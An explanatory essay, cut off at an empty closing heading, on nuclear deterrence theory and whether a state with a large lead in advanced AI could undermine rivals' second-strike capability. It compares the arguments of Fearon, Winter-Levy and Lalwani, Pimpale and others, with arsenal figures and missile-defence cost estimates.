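# Nuclear deterrence and second-strike logic when one state leads in advanced AI

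## How nuclear deterrence works, and what a one-sided AI lead would change

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack, or some other hostile act, by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each becoming able to devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Nine states now hold nuclear weapons. Some of them are also competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), which raises a problem that the founders of deterrence theory did not face. If one state, the "AI leader", had AI far more capable than any rival's, its rivals would still have their missiles and submarines. Whether those weapons would deter the AI leader depends on how deterrence works and which parts of it better AI could undo.

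### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A state can deter a rival from acting in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens to do the rival more harm than it would gain, for example by destroying its cities if it attacks. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed, as when a state hides its missiles so well that an attacker cannot count on destroying them. Nuclear strategy relies mostly on punishment, but the two overlap because missiles that can survive an attack can also be used to retaliate.

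Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that deterrence rests on a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

Suppose states A and B have 100 nuclear warheads each, and B has spread its warheads among silos, trucks and submarines. Even if a surprise attack by A destroys 90 of them, B can fire the other ten and destroy A's ten largest cities. Few gains, if any, would justify that loss, and A's planners can work this out in advance. B's planners can reason the same way about A. As long as both states can retaliate after being attacked, which is called having a second-strike capability, neither gains by striking first. This condition is known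 as mutual assured destruction (MAD). It also makes a crisis less dangerous, because a government that trusts its weapons to survive an attack has no need to fire them at the first alarm.

If B moved all its warheads to a single airfield, its arsenal would be as large as before, but one accurate warhead could disarm it, and another 900 warheads at the same airfield would not help. A would have a reason to attack, and B, knowing this, would have a reason to launch early. This is why strategists care more about how many weapons would survive an attack than about how many a state owns. Some theorists in Washington still dispute this point and want the United States to seek a larger or technically better arsenal so that it can compel its rivals. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, reject the arguments for seeking such an arsenal.

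A little algebra shows how much depends on the attacker's confidence. In a model of preemption, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lets V stand for what the attacker hopes to win, D for the damage it suffers if the victim retaliates, I for the cost of mounting the attack, and π for the probability that the first strike disarms the victim completely. Waiting is worth roughly zero, because peace holds. The attacker is then indifferent between striking and waiting when V reaches

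V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is ignored, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 100, equal to the damage. At 90 percent the prize need only be worth about 11, and at 99 percent about 1. Most of that fall comes before the attacker reaches 90 percent, so on these numbers a strike can become tempting while a real chance of retaliation remains. The model is crude because it treats one surviving warhead and a thousand as the same disaster and assumes that waiting is safe. A government expecting an attack would not believe that, and if waiting is dangerous, the threshold falls for both sides. Still, the model separates the chance of a disarming strike from the harm that follows if the strike falls short, and a new technology might change either.

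MAD also depends on conditions that Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on what it would take to dominate the world with AI. He writes that leaders must be alive and willing to order a second strike, their forces must be able to carry it out, and the strike must do harm that the attacker cares about. A leader whom everyone believed to be a pacifist would weaken the first condition. The last would be weaker if the attacking state had a national system of shelters or a dictator indifferent to citizens' deaths.

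Armed forces never fully embraced MAD as a plan. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that he did not think the military had ever supported the doctrine. MAD requires only enough surviving warheads to destroy an opponent's cities and industry, but the Air Force also wanted to be able to hit hardened military targets. Three terms from that tradition recur in the debate about AI. Counterforce means targeting a rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A splendid first strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim with no usable nuclear weapons. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing, but not eliminating, the harm from a rival's retaliation.

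### Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one missile. Its location is known, so the missile's protection is that an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy it and its crew can launch it within minutes. Many modern missiles carry several warheads that steer to separate targets, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that one such missile can destroy the contents of up to ten silos. This favours whoever shoots first. Russia and the United States have long kept missiles on high alert for this reason, and China is developing a similar posture. Firing on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed, is called launch on warning.

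The other land-based option is the road-mobile launcher, a large truck that carries and fires a missile. A truck is easy to destroy once found, so it survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China use them. The United States does not, for political reasons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that Americans would be too alarmed by nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

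Ballistic-missile submarines can stay submerged on patrol for months, and most analysts regard them as the hardest launchers to find. Bombers are the most exposed launchers while on the ground, but their crews can take off on warning, and commanders can recall them, unlike ballistic missiles. The United States keeps all three legs, on land, at sea and in the air, so that a flaw in one does not disarm it.

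Using any of this hardware to retaliate requires an order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders from leaders to crews. It must also prevent unauthorised launches. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a short essay by a graduate student, argues that a state can direct a second strike only through whatever part of NC3 survives the attack. The essay adds that leaders who doubt their own NC3 may lash out in a crisis when they would otherwise have deliberated. These systems already use AI. Secrecy makes it hard to judge how much, but Kristensen and Korda report that analysts assume AI mostly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators, and has no part in authorising a launch.

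Kristensen and Korda compile the yearly estimates of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They estimate that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally since updated for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same total, but largely the same people produced both sets of figures, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The tally puts the peak at roughly 70,300 warheads, in 1986. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. That ended a source of official data, so the estimates now rely more heavily on outside observation.

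| State | Stockpiled warheads | On land | At sea | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 long-range missiles, in silos and on trucks | 13 submarines | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 long-range missiles, all in silos | 14 submarines | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 475 long-range launchers, silo and mobile; 300 of intermediate range, about a third with a nuclear role | 6 submarines | 20 bombers |
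| France | 290 | None | 4 submarines | 50 aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | None | 4 submarines | None |
| India | 190 | 88 launchers | 3 submarines potentially operational | 48 aircraft |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 launchers | None operational | 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 50 launchers | 5 submarines, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | 50 aircraft |
| North Korea | 60 | Missiles of several ranges, total uncertain | None operational | None listed |

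The figures come from Kristensen and Korda and count equipment, which is quite different from counting weapons ready to fire. China has more long-range land launchers than either Russia or the United States, but it is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed. Its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, but according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a Chinese stockpile of 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter the size of the current Russian or American one.

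Britain currently relies on submarines alone for a second strike, though its F-35A aircraft are due to carry American nuclear bombs as well from the early 2030s. It has four of these submarines and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, carrying about 40 warheads. An attacker that caught the others in port and also found the one at sea would disarm the country. To disarm Russia, the same attacker would need to find several submarines and a fleet of missile-carrying trucks while destroying the silos within minutes. An AI leader might therefore be able to disarm one nuclear state long before another, and general claims about whether deterrence survives can hide that difference.

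### From one AI project to one AI state

The idea that AI might let its owner escape nuclear deterrence has separate origins. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on, leaving humans far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the consequences in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for a reading group, defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

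Bostrom asked whether a single AI project, which might be a company or a small team, could pull so far ahead that it would dictate the future. The faster AI improved after reaching human level, the wider the gap between the first project and the second would be. In a note attached to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied with historical cases in which a gradual lead might have been enough.

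The arithmetic is different for a state than for the project. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so tripling its own would roughly match everyone else combined. But a larger economy does not stop missiles launched from submarines, so a rival's second strike is a greater obstacle to domination by a state than the size of the rest of the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, holds that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability grew too fast for others to keep pace and this undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

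*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance," the AI leader can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence stays intact. Under a "strategic monopoly," the nuclear balance also breaks down, and rivals are at the leader's mercy. Applied to states, decisive strategic advantage means a strategic monopoly. Some authors assume that an AI lead would produce one. The preemption model described earlier, for example, treats the winner of the race to human-level AI as dominant in every domain, which leaves the loser no second strike. Whether winning the race would have that effect is disputed.

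How could an AI leader bring it about? Lalwani set out three ways to defeat a second strike in the 80,000 Hours interview:

1. Destroy the weapons, in a splendid first strike that catches every submarine and mobile launcher as well as the silos.
2. Block the order, by disabling the rival's NC3 so that surviving crews never receive a command to fire.
3. Intercept the missiles, with defences strong enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten retaliation.

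An attacker need not succeed completely at any one of them. If a strike destroys 95 percent of 400 warheads and defences stop nine in ten of the remaining 20, two get through. Whether two is few enough is a political judgement that no government has ever had to make.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are three views on how a one-sided AI lead would affect nuclear deterrence. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that nuclear weapons able to survive a first strike will probably still restrain an AI leader, because a major power is very hard to disarm and has many possible countermeasures. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could defeat those weapons by making the surveillance, missiles and interceptors needed for a disarming strike cheap enough to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals will act to prevent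 such a lead rather than wait to see its effects. Its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would turn that prospect into a deterrence regime based on threats of sabotage.

Much of the disagreement is over whether better sensors and data analysis can find every weapon at the same moment, and whether the defender can hide, jam or build fast enough to prevent that. How quickly each side can act matters as much as what is physically possible. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that strategic forces take a very long time to modify. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine, for example, formally began in 2020, and Kristensen and Korda expect its first patrol no earlier than 2031. If AI compresses decades of weapons research into a few years, a defender on that timetable may not get the forces it needs in time, even if it knows what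 they are.

Other disagreements would remain even if the engineering were settled. Rivals may not be able to measure an AI lead the way they can count an arsenal, and the lead may not stay with the state that holds it. Engineered pathogens might give a weaker state another way to retaliate, or the leader another way to attack. Some think the AI leader would need a strike that leaves its rival nothing to retaliate with, while others think damage limitation might be enough for a government that badly wanted to win.

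## The view that surviving nuclear weapons still restrain the AI leader

Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out this view in an article for *Foreign Affairs* and then at greater length to 80,000 Hours. The political scientist James Fearon defends it in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2025), defends a conditional version. These authors mostly write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon uses the term for everything from current language models to superintelligence, because he wants his argument to hold for all of them. The five argue that a state cannot turn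 wealth and strength into control over a rival that can still destroy its cities, though none denies that AGI could make its owner richer and stronger.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so a government can lose its cities even after winning every battle. Schelling thought this mattered more than the size of the explosion, which is what most people associate with the nuclear revolution.

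Before 1945, a state's safety depended on how its forces compared with its enemies', and so ultimately on its population, economy and allies. Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate how nuclear weapons changed this. The country has fewer than half as many people as South Korea, about a fourteenth as many as the United States and about a fiftieth as many as China. He argues that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now North Korea's own arsenal deters an invasion, as long as enough of it would survive a first strike.

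Fearon compares the older kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or by using a few nuclear weapons and being hit by some in return. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its conventional strength. Winter-Levy made much the same point to 80,000 Hours, calling it a "balance of nerves" and crediting the idea to Schelling and the theorist Robert Jervis.

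Made-up numbers show how a poor state can win such an auction. Suppose that a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side, and that an AI leader demands a change of government in a rival state. The change is worth 10 units to the AI leader, so it should back down once the risk of war passes 1 percent. Staying in power is worth 300 to the rival's rulers, so they will tolerate a risk of up to 30 percent. They can put their forces on alert, disperse their launchers and let the danger of an accident rise until the AI leader gives up, all without threatening to start a war on purpose. Neither side's limit in this example depends on the size of its economy. Real governments cannot see each other's limits, however, and two governments that each expect the other to back down first may get a war that neither wanted.

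This limits how far the AI leader can coerce other states. Winter-Levy places the limit at a state's core interests, such as its territory and the survival of its regime, because states will run the greatest risks to defend those. Other writers who worry more about AI accept this part of the argument. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government facing a threat to its sovereignty could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

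### What superior wealth has bought so far

Much of the historical case rests on comparisons with Russia and North Korea. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet American leverage does not extend to the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident over them. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still have little ability to force it to act against its will. The Russian ratio would be smaller after adjusting for Russia's lower prices, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

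Fearon adds that this American superiority has given Washington no noticeable ability to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. He thinks this is because Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than China, the United States or South Korea cares about removing him. If a thousandfold advantage has achieved so little, increasing it to ten-thousandfold through AI-driven growth might not achieve much more.

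North Korea is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. Fearon himself notes that Seoul lies close enough to the border for a conventional missile barrage to devastate it. Nobody invaded North Korea in the more than fifty years between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. Its arsenal probably makes the regime safer, but other things were already protecting it.

Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He expects nuclear weapons to prevent direct challenges to a nuclear state's core interests, whatever AGI does on the battlefield. He also doubts that victory would bring political control, since the United States, despite its military power, could not impose the government it wanted in Afghanistan or Iraq. Winter-Levy makes the same point about Vietnam and the Taliban. None of these opponents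 had nuclear weapons, so the cases show a separate obstacle, the difficulty of ruling people who resist. The agreement among these scholars is weaker evidence than four separate findings would be, because Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, co-commissioned Fearon's chapter and published Weisiger's article, and all of them reason from the same body of Cold War theory.

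### What a superintelligence could not do

The argument from resolve works only if the weaker state can still retaliate. Fearon thinks it could, because he expects both a disarming first strike and a nearly perfect defence to fail. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no way of testing them together. He also objects to arguments that allow any power consistent with physics. On that assumption, he writes, one can imagine endless threats and no protection against them, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI immediately. He calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

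He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do:

- It could not break the laws of physics, for instance by inventing faster-than-light travel.
- It could not predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order goes out.
- It could not say whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, since the answer depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.
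- It could not skip the work of organising people. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and then an army that has learned to use it, and each takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. People speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state, they suggest, might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair objection to anyone who dismisses the threat because it is vague, but it gives no positive reason to expect that disarmament would succeed. Fearon's limits are real, but he admits they are loose, and most leave room for a disarming strike. For example, choosing a submarine's patrol route by coin toss makes the choice unpredictable, but it does not make the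 submarine any quieter once it is under way.

### Proxy wars and the stability-instability paradox

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than the AI race, whether or not AGI would defeat deterrence, which they do not claim to know. If deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, states will take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate, and everyone will be in danger whoever wins. A government might let more junior officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It might even hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it, hoping that the prospect of a nuclear winter would deter an enemy with perfect missile defences. All these steps would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

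They then argue that intact deterrence would protect much less than everything a great power cares about. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' existence and Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea if China won the AI race. Losing the race, in their words, "means losing the power to police the globe", though the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

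Strategists call the underlying logic the stability-instability paradox. Mutual assured destruction makes a full-scale nuclear war less likely, but if both states are confident that neither will start one, each can fight smaller wars with less fear of escalation. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point lists the paradox among the Cold War ideas that policymakers will still find useful in thinking about AI.

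Suppose an AI leader and its rival both have a second-strike capability and back opposite sides of a civil war in a third country. The leader sends no troops, but it supplies autonomous drones, finds targets by satellite and breaks into the other side's communications. When the rival's client starts to lose, the rival can send more of its own equipment, which is inferior to the leader's, or soldiers, who would face the same drones. Its remaining option is to raise the risk of nuclear war. But on the scale used in the earlier example, winning may be worth only 5 to the rival and 10 to the leader, so the rival will accept a risk of half a percent and the leader 1 percent. The rival therefore gives way, and the leader can do the same thing in the next country. Goldstein and Salib expect this to produce many more wars without much more danger of an all-out nuclear one, if the leader refrains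 from invading states whose nuclear arsenals still work.

That condition may be hard to maintain. A government that has lost four clients may treat the fifth as a matter of survival, and its rival could easily miss the change. A nuclear arsenal also doesn't fully protect the homeland. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a few days of fighting that Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones far into Russia and used them to attack Russian airfields. Neither attack drew a nuclear response. Nuclear weapons seem to protect a country against conquest much better than against lesser attacks, which an AI leader would have many ways to carry out.

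A promise to retaliate with nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf is less believable than a threat to defend a state's own territory, because the protector puts its own cities at risk for someone else's, but it is more believable than the same promise to a distant client. Some governments are trying to strengthen their promises to allies anyway. Perry World House reports that in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans to enlarge France's arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to make other European states more secure.

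Scholars disagree about how often the AI leader would win these smaller wars. Goldstein and Salib think the side with stronger non-nuclear forces can generally expect to win a proxy war. Fearon agrees that early users of AGI might take or hold marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also worries that China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. In conventional war, he worries most about one state alone being able to find every intrusion in its own networks while crippling its enemy's military communications, though he does not know whether this is realistic. He guesses that AGI will favour defenders once several states have it, since attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Weisiger expects smaller gains even for a state that alone has AGI. In Ukraine,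 both sides answered drones with jamming and netting, and he thinks how fast an army can replace lost equipment will limit what AGI can do for it. A proxy war fought with AI might therefore be long and expensive for the leader as well, although a much richer leader could better afford it.

AI might also help the weaker side in a contest of nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make such threats more effective. One reason to think so is that a government cannot easily back down once it has handed part of a launch decision to a machine. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to the Modern War Institute. This kind of automation could extend nuclear protection to lesser interests, but with the risk that a fault starts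 a war. An AI leader could also automate its own threats, however.

### From a thousandfold lead to a far larger one

The historical cases differ greatly in wealth, but the most important condition hardly varies, since in both economic comparisons the richer state had to assume that the poorer one could retaliate. The cases are good evidence that wealth gives a state little coercive power while its rival has a surviving second strike. They are very little evidence about whether enough wealth, or enough AI, could remove that second strike, which is the possibility Pimpale raises in arguing that AI could make a disarming attack affordable.

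In the auction example, the leader gave up at a 1 percent risk because it stood to lose 1,000 for a prize of 10. To outbid rulers who will accept a 30 percent risk, it must cut the harm it expects from a war to about 33, a reduction of roughly 97 percent. If the dispute is over a client state and the rival will accept only a 2 percent risk, cutting the harm by a little more than half is enough. An AI leader could therefore start winning contests over secondary interests well before it could threaten a rival's survival. Fearon accepts that AGI might reduce the damage an attacker should expect, but he argues that the other side would respond with countermeasures and that few leaders would think a deliberate first strike worth the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

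American policy towards North Korea also reflects a choice, and the United States may be able to do more than it has done. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a missile defence costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not a force the size of Russia's. The average annual cost would be $175 billion, well under 1 percent of American output. An economy ten times as large could pay for ten such systems with the same share of its income. Whether ten would be enough against Russia is an engineering question, but even on Winter-Levy's account, a rich enough state might be able to pay for an effective defence against a small arsenal.

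An AI leader might also gain power over a nuclear-armed rival without entering a contest of nuclear threats. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of power could bypass nuclear weapons, though he notes that sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear states. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Slow economic dependence seems more plausible. A rival whose industries, networks and medicines all came from the AI leader might lose its independence over ten years without facing any demand serious enough to justify a nuclear threat.

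Winter-Levy and Lalwani make their largest concession about speed. Lalwani said that a very fast AI takeoff, in which systems pass from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". For Winter-Levy, a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. During that window, one side has a new capability that the other cannot yet counter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes this the main objection to relying on history. Its thought experiment gives the United States a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before that changed, and Moscow would have been tempted to strike first. In fact, weapons improved slowly enough for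 each side to protect its forces.

Winter-Levy expects some restraints to remain even after an overnight breakthrough. Armed forces would still have to test the new systems, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse an attack that they could never try out in full. Leaders might also hesitate, as American leaders did when only the United States had the bomb. He says no one can know how long the delay would last. The delay would protect the rival only if the rival used the time to move, hide or add to its weapons, and the rival's own bureaucracy might be just as slow.

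## The view that a large AI lead ends mutual vulnerability

Pimpale agrees that no state could disarm a major nuclear power today, but he attributes this to cost. In his view, every step of a disarming attack is physically possible, but no state has been able to pay for all of them at the necessary scale. If AI made weapons far cheaper for one state alone, that state might be able to afford such an attack.

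An AI leader might also get what it wants even if its rival's arsenal stayed intact. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the leader could outgrow the rival and make a series of demands, none of them worth fighting a nuclear war to resist.

### The price of disarming a rival

Some Cold War history supports the argument from cost. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983 which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. He adds that the United States could track nearly all Soviet missile submarines at the time. Missile defence was harder to afford. Nike-X, an American programme of the 1960s, relied on interceptors with such a short range that a large city might have needed several batteries, and the Johnson administration scaled it down in 1967.

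Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, think the technology is as much of an obstacle as the money. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years, in 2025 dollars. They write that none of these systems has been shown to be capable of stopping even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. If they are right, cheaper hardware would not be enough to make missile defence work.

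Pimpale measures the defender's advantage with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defender must spend to neutralize each dollar its rival spends. If one more missile costs the rival $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender needs to spend only ten cents.

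Those prices are illustrations, and the hundredfold cut from $10 million to $100,000 is larger than the one Pimpale forecasts. He expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million and leave the two sides spending equal amounts. If the AI leader fired two interceptors at each missile to allow for misses, it would still spend twice as much as its opponent.

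A rich state can afford a bad cost ratio, however, and with its fifteenfold economic advantage the United States could outspend Russia even at ten to one. The actual ratio seems to be far worse. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system like Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About $730 billion of that would go on interceptors in orbit, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. That comes to $73 billion for each missile in a simultaneous attack, and a tenfold cut would still leave it at $7.3 billion.

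General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects such estimates. He told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the price of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Pimpale would agree that old prices are a poor guide. But Washington Technology reported that Guetlein has conceded the space interceptors may cost too much to build.

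Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, assume a much lower price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they call an unlikely best case. Their interceptors must hit a missile while its engine is burning or, for Russia's new Sarmat, within 100 seconds afterwards. The table gives their results for an interceptor that adds 4 kilometres per second to its speed and launches 30 seconds after the missile does. The last column divides the initial cost by the number of missiles.

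| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Yearly replacement | Initial cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles with a hypothetical 100-second burn | 5,646 | $24.3 billion | $4.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 110 missiles from China's densest silo field, 190-second burn | 27,319 | $117.7 billion | $23.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, 245-second burn | 2,646 | $11.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

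These constellations have one interceptor within reach of each missile, with no allowance for misses. A tenfold cost cut would reduce the Chinese figure to about $107 million per missile. Another missile and silo probably costs China tens of millions of dollars rather than the $1 million in Pimpale's illustration, since he puts a single American interceptor silo at $21 million. On favourable assumptions, then, a tenfold cut brings the AI leader's cost per missile fairly close to China's, but not clearly below it.

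Pimpale would say that this comparison overstates what the defence must do. In his scenario, the leader destroys most of the rival's missiles before launch and needs to intercept only a few dozen. He thinks a defence against an intact arsenal would probably remain implausible. The total cost of surveillance, strike weapons and interceptors therefore matters more than the cost of any one of them, and it depends on how far AI can cut costs across the whole aerospace industry.

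### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale tests his forecast on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. He expects AI to automate most of the intellectual work in research and administration. His figures are enough for a simple calculation of the savings.

| | Rocket Lab | Firefly |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28% | 48% |
| Sales and administration | 21% | 22% |
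| Cost of revenues (mostly production) | 51% | 31% |
| Total saving if the first two fell to zero | about 2-fold | about 3-fold |
| Further cut in production needed for a 10-fold saving | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |

Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, production would also have to become 80 percent cheaper at Rocket Lab and 68 percent cheaper at Firefly. The production savings needed are in fact larger, because research also requires fuel, test sites and hardware that AI cannot supply for free.

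Pimpale answers that production also involves a lot of intellectual work. Its costs include the pay of manufacturing, quality and test engineers, and components whose prices cover the supplier's own research. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out their orientation, can cost over $100,000, although the camera sensor, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Military products also require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, which add to the cost. These examples make a large fall in production costs plausible, but he does not estimate what share of those costs is intellectual work. For the forecast to hold, that share must be at least two-thirds to four-fifths.

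Small companies are also a poor guide to mass production. Star trackers and rockets are expensive partly because manufacturers sell so few of them. In accounts compiled by edgar.tools, production rose from about 15 percent of Firefly's spending in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024 and 31 percent in 2025, as its sales nearly tripled. A factory making 100,000 interceptors would spread its research costs over so many units that making that research free would save little on each one. Large orders would make interceptors cheaper even without a lead in AI.

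Pimpale thinks that 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, but his estimate requires very low launch and manufacturing costs. Half the money would go to launching them at $100 a kilogram and half to building them at $100,000 each. The launch price depends on SpaceX's reusable Starship rocket, which has little to do with AI. SpaceX now charges about $4,200 a kilogram for a commercial launch on its Falcon 9. At that price, and with the $1.3 million interceptor that Lair and colleagues consider a best case, the same constellation would cost about $550 billion. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail every year, and replacing them would cost another $110 billion annually.

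The interceptors may be a bigger cost problem than the rockets, as analysts argued in Albon (2025), *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*. The United States already buys one interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, for $27 million to $30 million each. Even a tenfold cut would leave the price at about $3 million, thirty times what Pimpale allows for each interceptor in orbit.

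He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to $3 million, but doubts that AI would make its $21 million silo much cheaper, because the silo is mostly concrete and manual labour. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than fourfold. He suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to share construction costs. If ten could share the cost of one silo, the cost per interceptor would fall about eighteenfold, so the savings depend as much on the design of the whole system as on the price of the missile.

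The forecast could also be too cautious. Pimpale assumes AI that works like a large staff of fast, tireless colleagues, and he leaves out progress in robotics. A superintelligence that could run automated factories might also cut the cost of physical work. He considers manufacturing the main technical uncertainty, because production lines depend heavily on unwritten know-how. A tenfold cut by the mid-2030s is possible, but the accounts he cites support only a two- to threefold cut with any confidence.

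### More missiles or more AI for the defender

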